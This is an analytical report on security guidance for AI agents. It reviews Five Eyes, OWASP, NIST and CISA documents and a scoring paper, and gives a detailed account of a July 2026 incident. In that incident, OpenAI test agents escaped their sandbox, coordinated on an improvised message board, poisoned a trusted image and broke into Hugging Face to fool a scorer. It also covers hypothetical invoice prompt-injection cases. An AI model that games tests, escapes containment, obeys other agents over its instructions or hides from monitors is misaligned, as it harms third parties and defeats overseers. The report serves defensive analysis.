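The agencies intend human approval to catch such cases. They want designers or operators, never the agent, to decide which actions require approval, and a person to approve any high-impact action. For moderate stakes, they suggest requiring several agents to agree. This is a weaker safeguard because many injected instructions work on more than one model, as Dziemian and colleagues found in the contest they analysed.

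A person's approval also depends on what the screen shows. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* describes a request labelled "Schedule follow-up emails" that hides the use of five tools, one of which queries 50,000 customer records. At the furniture company, a clerk might approve "Update supplier record" without noticing that the update replaces a bank account number.

The agencies close by advising organisations to assume that agents "may behave unexpectedly" until security practices, tests and standards mature, and to put resilience, reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency. This means starting an agent on small, well-defined tasks, widening its access only when evaluations support it, and being able to return to an earlier version. An uncertain agent should stop and refer the matter to a person.

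This is probably the best part of the guidance, because an organisation can follow it without knowing what will make the agent go wrong. A payment that the bank can still reverse does less damage, whether a stranger or a misunderstanding caused it. The rule about stopping would also help in the case of the missing delivery note, if the agent recognised its uncertainty. But it would not stop an agent that found a password and saw no need to ask. The company would then depend on a barrier outside the model, such as human approval before the agent connects to an outside network. The agencies also suggest this approval where errors would do serious harm.

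### Whom the guidance protects

The agencies' guidance covers hijacking thoroughly and uninstructed actions fairly well. Its stated scope, which includes both threats to agents and risks from agents' behaviour, is broader than that of most of the 2025 frameworks. It largely omits hostile operators, and doesn't cover, for example, a fraudster who uses his own agent to email forged invoices. The attackers it describes compromise, impersonate or trick an organisation's agents, or publish malicious tools and agents under names that resemble trusted ones.

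The agencies also don't ask deployers to protect third parties. In the guidance, "third-party" nearly always refers to a component from an outside supplier or to an outside review. The scenarios mostly describe losses to the organisation, although the support example would also expose customers' account information. The agencies come closest in the appendix, where they advise owners to include only components whose risks, including "possible external effects", the owners fully understand and accept. An owner could follow this advice and still accept a risk to somebody else.

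Many of the controls would still benefit outsiders. If the invoice agent can't send mail to every supplier without approval, fewer suppliers will receive fraudulent messages. But once the messages have gone out, the recommended incident procedures are to detect, contain and recover from the agent's compromise, and the furniture company could do all three without telling any supplier. The agencies recommend sharing intelligence with "trusted partners", which may not include suppliers.

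### Sixteen frameworks and 193 threats

For threat modelling, ASD's ACSC and its partners point organisations to OWASP's work and MITRE ATLAS. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems*, published in March 2026, two months before the guidance, scores sixteen such frameworks on how well each deals with 193 threats to systems in which several agents share tools, memory and tasks. It is by three researchers at Crew Scaler, an organisation awaiting non-profit status in the US.

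A framework receives 1 for a threat if it offers minimal guidance, 2 if it offers moderate or indirect guidance, and 3 if it offers a direct and specific remedy. Since there is no zero, a framework that ignored every threat would still average 1. "Coverage" is the share of the 193 threats for which a framework scores 2 or 3. These are the four highest results:

| Framework | Coverage | Share with a score of 3 |
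|---|---|---|
| OWASP Agentic Security Initiative | 65.3% | 14.5% |
| CDAO toolkit | 62.2% | 4.7% |
| ATFAA-SHIELD | 62.2% | 3.1% |
| MITRE ATLAS | 52.8% | 9.8% |

OWASP is counted as covering 126 threats, but it has a direct remedy for only 28 of them. Its score is for five documents combined, so a company that reads only the Top 10 shouldn't expect the same coverage. The lowest score, 6.2%, went to a set of ethical guidelines from the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit.

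The toolkit in second place comes from the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO). CDAO's *GenAI Toolkit Operationalizes Guidelines & Guardrails Memo* (2024) describes it as a set of assessments and tools that help leaders of generative AI projects put an earlier policy memo into practice. It covers seven project stages, with checkpoints, and lists about 100 software tools. A project team must take steps against prompt injection and poisoned data, test the system with simulated attacks, prepare for incidents, and watch for changes in the system's behaviour after launch.

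This practical detail gave CDAO the highest scores for development and operation, while OWASP led for design. CDAO's lead in operation is negligible, at 1.651 to OWASP's 1.642. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* found little in the CDAO toolkit about threats specific to groups of agents, such as agents that deceive each other. The toolkit probably still ranked high both because much of the work of securing agents is the same as for other generative AI and because the scoring favours documents with a wide scope.

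The sixteen frameworks also include three earlier documents by the NSA, CISA and allied agencies, which scored lower. In the two more general ones, the researchers found no guidance on how agents should verify each other. The May guidance came too late to be scored, but it addresses this problem with separate identities for agents and authenticated messages between them.

### The strongest and weakest categories

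The 193 threats fall into nine categories of very unequal size:

| Category | Threats | Best framework | Its average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-tool coupling | 21 | OWASP | 2.00 |
| Data leakage | 34 | CDAO | 1.71 |
| Injection | 7 | OWASP, CDAO and ATLAS | 2.14 |
| Identity and provenance | 19 | OWASP | 2.16 |
| Memory poisoning | 16 | OWASP | 2.12 |
| Non-determinism | 34 | CDAO | 1.68 |
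| Trust exploitation | 34 | ATLAS | 2.09 |
| Timing and monitoring | 12 | ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency | 1.83 |
| Workflow architecture | 16 | ATLAS | 2.06 |

Averaged over all sixteen frameworks, non-determinism has the lowest score (1.231), followed by data leakage (1.340). Memory poisoning has the highest, at 1.578.

Non-determinism means that an agent may act differently given the same input. The invoice agent could handle a hundred test invoices correctly and still mishandle an identical one later. Of the nine categories, this one comes closest to uninstructed action, since an agent's behavior can vary without an attacker. The low score is a fair criticism of frameworks that rely on testing an agent once before launch, but it may understate the value of simple limits. Google's framework, one of the sixteen, uses fixed rules outside the model to check each action the model requests.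 A payment limit enforced this way works however much the model's choices vary.

The score for data leakage is harder to interpret because some of the threats concern details such as GPU memory. A framework for agent developers could reasonably leave those threats to whoever runs the data centre.

Every framework received the minimum score on five threats. Three of these involve specialised planning methods, which many agents don't use. Another is a catch-all category, "Other Multi-Agent Trust Exploitation Risks", and it is hard to see how a framework could offer a specific remedy for that.

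### Can 65.3% be less than a majority?

The abstract of *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* states that "No reviewed framework achieves majority coverage of any single category." This can't be right if coverage means the share of threats with a score of at least 2. By that measure, OWASP covers 65.3% of all the threats, so it must cover more than half the threats in at least one of the nine categories.

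The averages for single categories lead to the same conclusion. OWASP averaged 2.16 on the 19 identity and provenance threats, for a total of 41. If it had scored 1 on all of them, the total would be 19. The other 22 points must come from threats where it scored 2 or 3, and each of those adds at most two points, so OWASP must have scored 2 or 3 on at least 11 of the 19, a majority.

No category's average over all sixteen frameworks reaches 1.6, which the researchers treat as the level at which a majority of frameworks provide meaningful coverage. A chart caption suggests that this is what they meant, so the claim seems to be about the frameworks as a group, and the abstract wrongly applies it to each one separately.

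Even the claim about the group depends on the chosen cutoff. If frameworks scored only 1s and 2s, an average above 1.5 would mean that more than half the scores were 2s, and two categories are above 1.5. But scores of 3 raise the average without adding to the number of threats covered, so the averages alone can't show whether there is a majority. Counting the scores directly would have been better.

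### How far to trust the scores

The researchers used generative AI to produce the list of threats. They wrote a technical description of multi-agent systems, in 86 chapters, then had a model look for threats in each part. The prompts required the model to explain why each threat differed from the known risks of a single AI system. This was supposed to keep familiar problems off the list, but a language model will usually supply such an explanation whether or not the difference is real. One entry, for example, concerns attackers who capture keystrokes so that a reviewer approves something by accident, which is an ordinary web security problem with only a slight link to groups of agents.

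The model generated about 1,700 candidate threats. Only one professional, who held an NVIDIA certification in agentic AI, carried out the first review, revising or removing some of them. The researchers describe the threats as plausible rather than confirmed. The last phase of their work, a literature search for each threat, was still in progress.

Every threat counts equally, so the results also depend on how the model divided up the subject. Injection, the attack that researchers have demonstrated most often, accounts for 7 of the 193 threats (less than 4%), while non-determinism accounts for almost 18%. The real imbalance is smaller because some threats in other categories also involve injected text, but a framework still gains little in this ranking from being good at stopping injection.

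A score of 2 seems easy to get. The US Government Accountability Office's 2021 accountability framework, written for oversight of federal agencies, reached 40.9% coverage with 79 scores above the minimum, all of them 2s, even though the researchers found no specific technical controls in it. A security team that chose a framework by its coverage could end up with good audit questions but no instructions for protecting an agent.

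The scoring also has smaller problems. The researchers credit OWASP with leading in five of the nine categories, but their table has it first in only four, including a three-way tie. Their description of the method includes no measure of whether two people would give the same scores. Given these weaknesses, the gap between 65.3% and 62.2% means very little. The gap between OWASP and the lowest score, 6.2%, is large enough to remain even with a good deal of error, and is what one would expect between a detailed set of guides for agents and a short ethical worksheet.

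### Threats to outsiders in the scoring

None of the nine categories is about attacks on outsiders. Some threats could hurt outsiders indirectly, such as when an agent leaks customers' data, but the researchers assess each threat as a weakness of the system that contains the agents. A framework gets no credit for helping a company warn people its agent has harmed, or for helping a business that faces a fraudster's agent.

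The choice affects the scores. A tenth category of 34 threats to third parties, as many as in the largest existing categories, would have lowered OWASP's coverage to 55.5% if OWASP had covered none of them.

The paper's origin partly explains the omission. It was a response to CAISI's request for information, which anyone could answer, so its publication doesn't imply that the US government endorses it. CAISI asked which threats are unique to multi-agent systems and which frameworks are most relevant, and it excluded the misuse of agents for cyberattacks. But respondents could still discuss third parties, because one question was about managing the risks of agents' interactions with "humans who are not using the AI agent system directly", which describes the furniture company's suppliers.

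### Agents in NIST's Cybersecurity Framework

In *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information*, Riggs, Hamin and colleagues (2026) report wide agreement among respondents to CAISI's request. Most thought that agents bring new security threats and that basic cybersecurity practices remain relevant but need adapting. The Five Eyes agencies similarly advise organisations to handle agent security within their existing frameworks instead of as a separate discipline.

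Metin, Karaca and colleagues (2026) had already made one such adaptation in *Securing Agentic AI with the NIST Cybersecurity Framework 2.0*. They reviewed 30 papers from 2024 and 2025 and sorted the threats by whether they target an agent's reasoning, tools, memory or dealings with other agents. They then matched threats and defences to the six functions of NIST's general framework: govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover.

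This arrangement helps companies find tasks that are easy to miss in a list of threats. Under "identify", a company would add the agent's tools and stored knowledge to its inventory of things to protect. Under "respond", it might withdraw a single tool from a misbehaving agent or isolate the whole agent. "Recover" is the most valuable addition. After an attack on the invoice agent's memory, the furniture company might restore last week's backup and bring back the same false bank account number. Metin and colleagues therefore recommend cleaning the memory as part of recovery and, if the model has a backdoor, returning to an earlier version of it.

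They disagree with the agencies about human oversight, which they consider too slow for agents. They suggest adding automated oversight, possibly by "police" agents that watch the others and "doctor" agents that correct them. The agencies also acknowledge that agents can outpace human monitoring, but they keep a person in charge of high-impact actions. For payments, the agencies have the better argument, because an hour's delay usually does little harm and an attacker could hijack the police agent too.

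The review contains no scores, so it can't be used to confirm or correct the ranking of the sixteen frameworks. It also isn't independent of them, since its four threat groups come from OWASP and it cites both MAESTRO and ATFAA. It has much the same limits, too. Metin and colleagues excluded research on using agents for security work, and their advice on communication after an incident concerns flaws in the AI supply chain. Under that advice, the furniture company would notify the developer of a faulty model, but it might not notify a timber merchant who had received a fraudulent email from the company's agent.

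## The intrusion into Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack when hundreds of its agents, without being told to, got out of the test environment and broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. They did much the same as the hypothetical invoice agent that logs in to a supplier's system, but to a real company and on a far larger scale.

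The test was ExploitGym, in which an agent must exploit an assigned flaw to retrieve a secret string. OpenAI kept the agents in sandboxes with no direct internet access, but let them install software through Artifactory, a package store made by JFrog and hosted by OpenAI. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) estimates that an experimental model ran about 95% of the agents involved, and that GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public, ran the rest. OpenAI had trained the experimental model to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents, and never meant to release it. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

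To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI had switched off several safeguards, including the filters that block dangerous hacking requests. The models were also less inclined to refuse, and the agents lacked the standing instructions and automatic reviewer that OpenAI uses in its products. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company had monitors that check a model's written reasoning for misconduct but didn't run them on these tests.

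### Early signs in May and June

In its technical report, OpenAI traces the behaviour to training runs in the spring. On 8 May, OpenAI unintentionally gave an agent an impossible spreadsheet task, which depended on files the agent couldn't reach. The agent tried to reach the internet through Artifactory, a package store, but failed and left a file in the store. Four days later, another agent left a note in Artifactory asking whether anyone had a file it was missing. Other agents found such notes and added their own, using Artifactory as a message board. By 26 May, agents had reached the internet through Artifactory.

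All the agents used the same service to install software, with shared credentials, so the service connected agents that OpenAI intended to keep apart. OpenAI had assumed that the service would carry only software.

OpenAI had several chances to notice what the agents were doing. An internal team saw both the messages and the forbidden internet access in late May. On 26 June, agents gained administrator rights to Artifactory, and a monitoring tool raised an alert the next day. The staff on call traced the alert to an ExploitGym test but advised that the test could continue. OpenAI took Artifactory offline only after the agents' traffic crashed it on 4 July. It then rebuilt the service, which erased the messages, and blocked the flaw it knew about. The leaders of that response didn't realise agents had been communicating with each other, and tests resumed on 7 July.

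### The attack, 8 to 13 July

By the next day, agents were on the internet again and had started a new message board.

| Date | What the agents reached | Assumption that failed |
|---|---|---|
| 8 July | The public internet | The repairs had sealed the test environment |
| 9 July | A program that a customer of the cloud company Modal was running | Only its owner would use a program that needed no login |
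| 10 July | 14 working credentials of Hugging Face users, exposed online | Users keep their credentials secret |
| 11 July | Hugging Face's production servers | An uploaded dataset can't control the computer that processes it |
| 12 July | Administrator-level access to several groups of servers | Internal barriers would contain an intruder |
| 13 July | Private source code | Anyone on the company's private network belongs there |

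About 1,200 agents used the message board in this period, sending over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of these agents joined the attack. They ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers, the servers that process datasets, and took full control of at least one machine. They went from access to a single worker to administrator-level access in less than 13 hours.

Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 actions by the intruders. Its summary, quoted at length in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), lists five customer datasets as the only customer content the agents accessed. All five seemed connected to ExploitGym or a related test called CyberGym. InfoQ's *Swarm of OpenAI Agents Exploit Artifactory Zero-Day to Escape Sandbox* reports that customer data "remained untouched", which understates the agents' access. Hugging Face did find that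 nobody had tampered with its public models and datasets.

The attack was already fading when Hugging Face locked the agents out on 13 July. Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including the main coordinators, had stopped running. Wijk and colleagues don't know why, but suspect that an outside process ended the runs.

### How OpenAI found out

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) appeared on 16 July and attributed the intrusion to AI agents of unknown origin. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data.

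Meanwhile, agents were still active inside OpenAI. On 19 July they gained administrator access to a research cluster, and an alert that day finally led OpenAI to stop the ExploitGym tests. The investigators found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face to revoke them. According to a talk by OpenAI staff, recounted in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), Hugging Face replied that it had already revoked them because the intruder had used them. This exchange took place on 20 July, nine days after agents first ran code on Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI disclosed the incident publicly on 21 July.

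Hugging Face detected, stopped and announced the attack before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. The frameworks of 2025 and the May guidance rely on the operator to monitor its agents and respond when they misbehave. Relying on OpenAI to do this would have left Hugging Face without help until a week after the attack had ended.

### What the agents were trying to achieve

In its first announcement, OpenAI (2026) said that the models had broken in to get ExploitGym's solutions and cheat on the test, and Hugging Face came to the same conclusion. Wijk and colleagues, however, report that within hours of finding each other, the agents had worked out how to produce the secret string for any task without solving it. But the agents had read the ExploitGym paper and believed that an automatic scorer would also check how they had obtained the string. On this account, they attacked Hugging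 Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it.

The evidence is consistent with both accounts. Wijk and colleagues had a model classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It labelled 97 as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or records of earlier attempts. It labelled the scorer as the main motive for about 60% of the agents and solutions or records for about 30%. The investigators didn't have time to check these labels carefully.

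The agents were wrong about how they were scored. OpenAI's version of the scorer checked only the string, so they could have passed without attacking anyone, and the intrusion didn't improve their scores.

Tasks that may have no solution were a large part of the cause. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents were also more likely to join the board when OpenAI let them reason for longer.

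The agents were not instructed to take these actions. According to Wijk and colleagues, the instructions limited each agent to the assigned flaw, and many agents acknowledged in their reasoning that Hugging Face was out of bounds. Forlini (2026) points out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI's report omits the prompt. Outsiders therefore can't check the exact wording of the instructions.

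### Agents that steered other agents

Text from other agents changed what these agents did, much as hidden instructions in an invoice might, although no outsider had hijacked them. One agent stopped before running code at Hugging Face because its task didn't cover outside systems. Another then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. The first agent treated this as authorisation and carried on, although the second had no right to give permission.

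Of the 533 agents active on the board while the attack was growing, over 90% quickly joined in. Some agents also persuaded others to risk or end their own runs in experiments that might help the group, so messages could disable an agent as well as redirect it.

OpenAI's account quotes agents that refused to take part, and one that vetoed a plan to email a dataset's owner. Wijk and colleagues found that such objections very rarely changed what agents did. Their search found only three to six agents that considered alerting a person, and none did.

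Agents that stole credentials posted them on the board, and agents in separate tests used them. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model found material that earlier agents had left in Artifactory and used it to regain administrator access. The danger remained after the earlier runs ended because any agent that came across the stolen access could still use it.

Agents also attacked the supply of software to OpenAI's own tests. Beginning on 9 July, they replaced a trusted image (a packaged, ready-to-run program) in Artifactory's cache with one they controlled. They wanted OpenAI's system to run the substitute as the target of a task, which would have made the task solvable. OpenAI found no evidence that the substitute ever ran, but any other test that requested the trusted image could also have received it.

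### Which frameworks would have applied

OWASP's list was seven months old when the attack took place, and the May guidance came out a week before the first incident in OpenAI's account of the training runs. Both covered most of what went wrong inside OpenAI:

| Event | OWASP entry | Risk group in the May guidance | Party that could act on the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents misused shared and stolen credentials | ASI03 Identity and Privilege Abuse | Privilege | OpenAI as operator |
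| Agents took goals from other agents' messages | ASI01 Agent Goal Hijack, ASI07 Insecure Inter-Agent Communication | Structural | OpenAI as developer and operator |
| Agents replaced a trusted image | ASI04 Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities | Design and configuration | OpenAI as operator, JFrog as supplier |
| Agents pursued a passing score by forbidden means | ASI10 Rogue Agents | Behaviour | OpenAI as developer and operator |
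| Agents broke into Hugging Face | None written for the victim | None written for the victim | OpenAI only, through the controls above |

ASI07, which covers forged or altered messages, fits this incident poorly because most messages on the board were genuine, but the board shouldn't have existed. On 13 July, some agents began signing their messages cryptographically after one agent had accidentally impersonated another. The May guidance recommends authenticated messages, but in this case they would only have made the attackers better organised. A signature can prove which agent wrote "GO", but not that the agent had authority to order an attack.

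Other parts of the guidance would have been more useful. A separate identity for each agent would have replaced the shared credentials, and human approval for outside connections might have caught the first internet access in May. The advice to give agents only low-risk tasks doesn't help a developer that needs to find out how dangerous its models are.

Neither document would have helped Hugging Face much, because the software that processed the malicious dataset wasn't an AI agent and needed ordinary security measures. OpenAI's new incident plan partly fills one gap in both documents by specifying who makes decisions about notifying affected parties.

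The law may be the victim's main recourse, but it is unclear how it applies. Schneier asks why the authorities haven't charged OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, and compares the case to the Morris worm of 1988, another experiment that escaped. However, Robert Morris released his worm on purpose, whereas OpenAI was trying to contain its agents. CyberScoop's news article *OpenAI* reported in late August that 15 state attorneys general had asked the company for more details and that Alabama's had issued a subpoena.

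### OpenAI's lessons

After the incident, OpenAI built a test to measure how often a model compromises outside infrastructure while working on ExploitGym. In preliminary experiments, running the model with the software and standing instructions from OpenAI's products could reduce this rate more than 100-fold. The automatic reviewer would also have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each record OpenAI tested.

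These are large effects for measures that OpenAI already had. But OpenAI's phrase "can drop over 100x" may describe the best case, and the company doesn't give the underlying rates. In a similar OpenAI test, Sol overstepped in 48% of runs. A hundredfold drop from that rate would leave about one run in 200, or roughly 100 in 20,000. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in July, and a single agent was enough to start the message board. However, most of the attackers joined after reading other agents' messages, so fewer instigators might have meant far fewer followers.

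Some safeguards had to be off because the filters on hacking requests would have blocked the test, but monitoring the agents' reasoning wouldn't have interfered with it. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. It now requires them whenever it gives tools to a model at least as capable as Sol during training or testing. Staff are expected to pause the training or test if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. That rule matters as much as the monitors, because OpenAI received an alert on 27 June and let the test continue.

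OpenAI also found causes in training. In one training run that contributed to the experimental model, agents increasingly probed systems outside their tasks, and some earned rewards by doing so. OpenAI believes its training for authorised teamwork led agents to improvise the message boards. It now plans to reward agents for stopping when a task is broken and to teach them to distrust unauthorised instructions.

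OpenAI's main advice for defenders in general is to use several independent controls and never assume that any one of them will hold. It also expects attackers to use groups of agents like these deliberately, so an organisation can no longer count on an intrusion slowing down while a person decides what to do next.

### What the independent investigators could check

Wijk and colleagues worked at OpenAI for six days. The company limited their investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July and could remove non-public information from their report. The investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, how effective the safeguards were, or how OpenAI responded. The investigators didn't see OpenAI's report before publication or verify its claims, so the hundredfold figure is based only on OpenAI's experiments.

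The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, which they believe cover a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the message board. This was far too much to read, so they delegated most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the incident. Sol made mistakes and often adopted the viewpoint of the agents it was analysing, and the investigators can't rule out that it lied. At least 96 transcripts also contained false records of the agents' own actions, though those found were small and obvious tests. The counts of agents and messages are therefore more reliable than the findings about motives.

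Wijk and colleagues took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. They acknowledge that their wish not to discourage developers from inviting outside investigators affected some decisions about wording and redactions, but they stand by their conclusions.

### Restrictions on the models defenders could use

Several reports of the incident mention that AI companies' safety rules hampered Hugging Face's responders, which Hugging Face first disclosed on 16 July. The responders first tried to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events with leading commercial models, but the providers' filters blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, a downloadable model, on its own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from leaving the company.

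The account is first-hand and plausible, but InfoQ and other outlets repeat it without adding independent evidence. Hugging Face doesn't name the providers or estimate how much time it lost. It reports that the analysis took hours instead of the usual days, and its own AI-assisted monitoring had already detected the intrusion. The filters made the responders change tools, but nothing in the disclosure suggests that the delay let the agents get any further.

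Willison (2026), in *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*, calls the episode the strongest case yet that unequal access to models makes software harder to secure. Access was unequal because OpenAI had turned off its filters for the attacking agents, while Hugging Face ran into filters on the models it tried. But filters stopped every attempt by GPT-5.5 in the original ExploitGym study, so removing them would help attackers too. Hugging Face doesn't argue against such filters, and advises defenders to have a capable model ready on their own machines before an incident.

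Another solution is to check who is asking. Brockman, OpenAI's president, writes in *The Defender's Window* that the company had begun earlier in the year to release its cyber capabilities only to trusted defenders. OpenAI added Hugging Face to its programme for such defenders only after the attack. A business like the furniture company would have to apply before it was attacked, or own hardware that can run a large model.

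## Three US documents of autumn 2026, one for each kind of threat

US agencies published three documents on AI agents within seven weeks. In October, NIST, the NSA and CISA issued advice on actions that agents take without being told to. On 9 November, NIST published a draft taxonomy of attacks on AI systems, especially agents. On 30 November, CISA warned about criminals and spies who run their own agents. None of the three documents creates a legal duty.

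### Incidents in training and evaluation

NIST, NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) on 16 October, after a summer of several escapes by AI models, including the Hugging Face intrusion. Johnson's *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all said their models had got out of test environments and hacked real organisations or websites. Many of the companies' own researchers think there may have been hundreds or even thousands of similar escapes, though nobody seems to have counted them.

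The agencies wrote the ten voluntary practices mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision. *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents* (Hale, 2026) adds that unreleased models and models with reduced safeguards are a particular concern. The practices "may also apply" to companies that merely deploy agents. In a press release four days later, the NSA (2026) urged every organisation that uses such systems to adopt the practices. The furniture company could follow most of the advice, but it has little use for the parts on protecting a model's weights because it only rents its model.

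The central term, "SI control incident", means an event in which one or more agents take significant actions without instruction from the operator or any "adversarial source". Those actions must also compromise a policy, control or security measure that the operator put in place to limit the task or keep humans in charge. The limit can be implicit, so the invoice agent's login to a supplier's system could count even if nobody had explicitly forbidden it. An incident can happen in development, testing or everyday use, and it need not affect anyone outside the company.

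A control near-miss is an event that stopped short of a control incident but created a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. For example, the invoice agent might plan to use the supplier's password, but a clerk happens to close the session first. Near-misses are worth recording because they can expose a weak control before anyone gets hurt. OpenAI appears to have had a near-miss on 8 May, when an agent tried and failed to reach the internet.

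The word "significant" is a weak point in the definition. The agencies ask each organisation to set its own criteria and severity scores, and list severity scoring among the areas for future work. Without a common scale, two companies could classify the same event differently, and comparing their totals would be of little use.

### Ten practices in five stages

The first practice, **Prepare**, is to build technical controls. Operators should apply least privilege, state the task's limits in the agent's instructions, and route any network traffic through a monitored gateway. Where possible, they should use single-use infrastructure and keep agents to the intended communication channels, an obvious response to the message boards that OpenAI's agents improvised. They should also look for ways an agent could keep running unnoticed, especially by copying its model's weights. The agencies tell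 operators to expect agents to "frequently" find and exploit weaknesses. This is blunter than the Five Eyes guidance in May, which warned only that agents may behave unexpectedly.

The second practice is to prepare the organisation through drills, a channel for reports from affected third parties, and partnerships with independent external auditors. Johnson reports a dispute over who those auditors should be. Critics say that OpenAI and Anthropic depend too much on a few small research organisations such as METR and Redwood Research, whose staff investigated the Hugging Face intrusion. The critics ask why the companies don't hire established incident response firms.

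**Detect.** Operators should monitor for unexpected activity, then check and protect the monitors. METR's president, Chris Painter, told Congress in October that leading AI companies rely almost entirely on other AI systems to watch models being tested, because there is too much data for people to read. Johnson takes the guidance as a warning against relying on AI alone for monitoring. But the sentence Johnson quotes is about using AI to test the controls by attacking them, which the agencies accept only where a stray action couldn't harm a critical system.

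The **Respond** practices are to collect, keep and analyse evidence, and to limit and shut down the unwanted activity. An operator whose agent is inside somebody else's network shouldn't wait for an analysis before stopping it, even though evidence comes first in the numbering. The agencies want organisations to apply the practices continuously throughout an incident, so the numbers needn't be a strict order.

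**Recover.** Operators should verify and strengthen containment before they let agents resume. Johnson reports that executives should help decide whether to pause or restart a project, after hearing about the risks. OpenAI's premature restart of its tests on 7 July is a good argument for this.

**Report.** The last three practices are to coordinate with affected parties, notify the government and share information publicly.

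### NIST's draft taxonomy

The draft, numbered SP 2400-102, is a new edition of the taxonomy of adversarial machine learning that NIST first finalised in 2024. Vassilev and Hamin of NIST wrote it with Oprea of Northeastern University, Fordyce of ElevenLabs, and Davies of the UK AI Security Institute. NIST (2026) describes the draft's focus as attacks on agents and the measures that reduce them. It is intended for people who design, develop, deploy, evaluate or govern AI systems.

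The draft is open for public comment until 18 December, so the details may change. Even the final version will only provide a common vocabulary for later standards and practice guides, with no requirements for companies to meet. Any practical effect will come from other documents that use its terms.

The main addition is a separate index of attacks on agents, alongside a general index of attacks on AI systems. Readers can use either index to find an attack in the document and refer to it precisely. Precise references are useful because OWASP and the Five Eyes agencies already use "rogue agents" in different senses. The furniture company's contract could require the supplier of its agent to test for particular attacks in the index, and an incident report could later cite the same entries. The separate index also saves agent developers from picking the relevant entries out of a longer list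 that covers every kind of machine learning.

The taxonomy classifies an attack by several features. For the stranger's invoice with hidden instructions, an analyst would record that the target is a generative model, that the attack happens after deployment, and that the attacker wants the agent to make a payment. The attacker's capability is control over one document that the agent will read, and the attacker may know almost nothing about the system. Each of these features can help the analyst assess defences. For example, an attacker who needs so little knowledge can send the same invoice to many firms, so the furniture company gains little by keeping its agent's design secret.

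The taxonomy covers a fraudster's own agent only if its invoices contain hidden instructions for other companies' agents. For ordinary forgeries, CISA's alert is more relevant.

### CISA's alert on attack toolkits

In CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), "framework" means a toolkit, not a security framework. An agentic offensive framework is software in which AI agents automate stages of a cyberattack. CISA names five: ARTEX, Cairn, PentAGI, HexStrike and Cyber Strike AI. *CISA responding to ‘numerous’ AI attacks on federal, state agencies* (Greig, 2026) describes them as platforms for penetration testing, in which specialists break into a system, ordinarily with the owner's permission, to find its weaknesses.

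By November, CISA had responded to "numerous" incidents involving these toolkits at federal civilian agencies, state and local governments, and operators of critical infrastructure. A spokesperson declined to tell Greig how many federal agencies were affected. The alert is therefore good evidence that attackers use agents against real targets, but not of how often they do so or how often they succeed.

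According to CISA, the toolkits let attackers work faster, target more organisations and try more routes into each one, but don't change attackers' methods or the vulnerabilities they exploit. Brett Leatherman, head of the FBI's cyber division, said some attackers using ARTEX went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours (Ana Maria Constantin, 2026, *FBI Countershift runs 90 days across all 55 field offices*).

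*ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (Zorz, 2026) cites the UK's National Cyber Security Centre as saying that the toolkits sacrifice stealth for speed. CISA accordingly advises defenders to look for sudden bursts of activity, disabled security tools and unusual outgoing traffic. That advice may become less useful if the toolkits become stealthier, but CISA's advice to remove unneeded systems from the internet should remain useful.

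Zorz also reports an argument by Florian Roth, of the security company Nextron Systems, that agents let attackers closely study targets they used to ignore. Skilled attackers were scarce and concentrated on valuable targets, so everyone else faced only crude automated scans. An agent can examine a small company's custom software, forgotten web addresses and old versions of its website. This fits with CISA's claim that the methods are the same. The furniture company's badly written ordering page was always a weakness, but until recently a capable attacker was unlikely to spend an afternoon on it. Roth concludes that organisations should expose to outsiders only what people need for their jobs. The reasoning is persuasive, but it is an argument about costs, and figures on whether small firms are in fact suffering more tailored attacks would help to test it.

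CISA recommends ten actions:

- **To reduce exposure**, organisations should limit the systems they connect to the internet, install security updates promptly, use login methods that resist phishing, apply least privilege, and divide networks into separate segments.
- **To detect intrusions**, they should store logs on a separate, protected platform and improve their detection of automated attacks.
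- **To respond**, they should rehearse incident plans, name people who can carry out containment steps approved beforehand, and practise preserving evidence.

All ten are for organisations that defend networks. CISA asks nothing here of the companies whose models drive the toolkits, although model refusals and account bans by these companies are among the few measures that directly restrict attackers.

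CISA provides the alert "as is" for information only, but the alert links to a binding directive that tells federal civilian agencies which security updates to install first. It also lists six resources from the FBI, the Canadian and British cybersecurity centres, Google, Microsoft and a group of agencies that includes CISA. The list doesn't include NIST's draft or the October practices, although CISA co-wrote the practices.

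### The FBI's Countershift campaign

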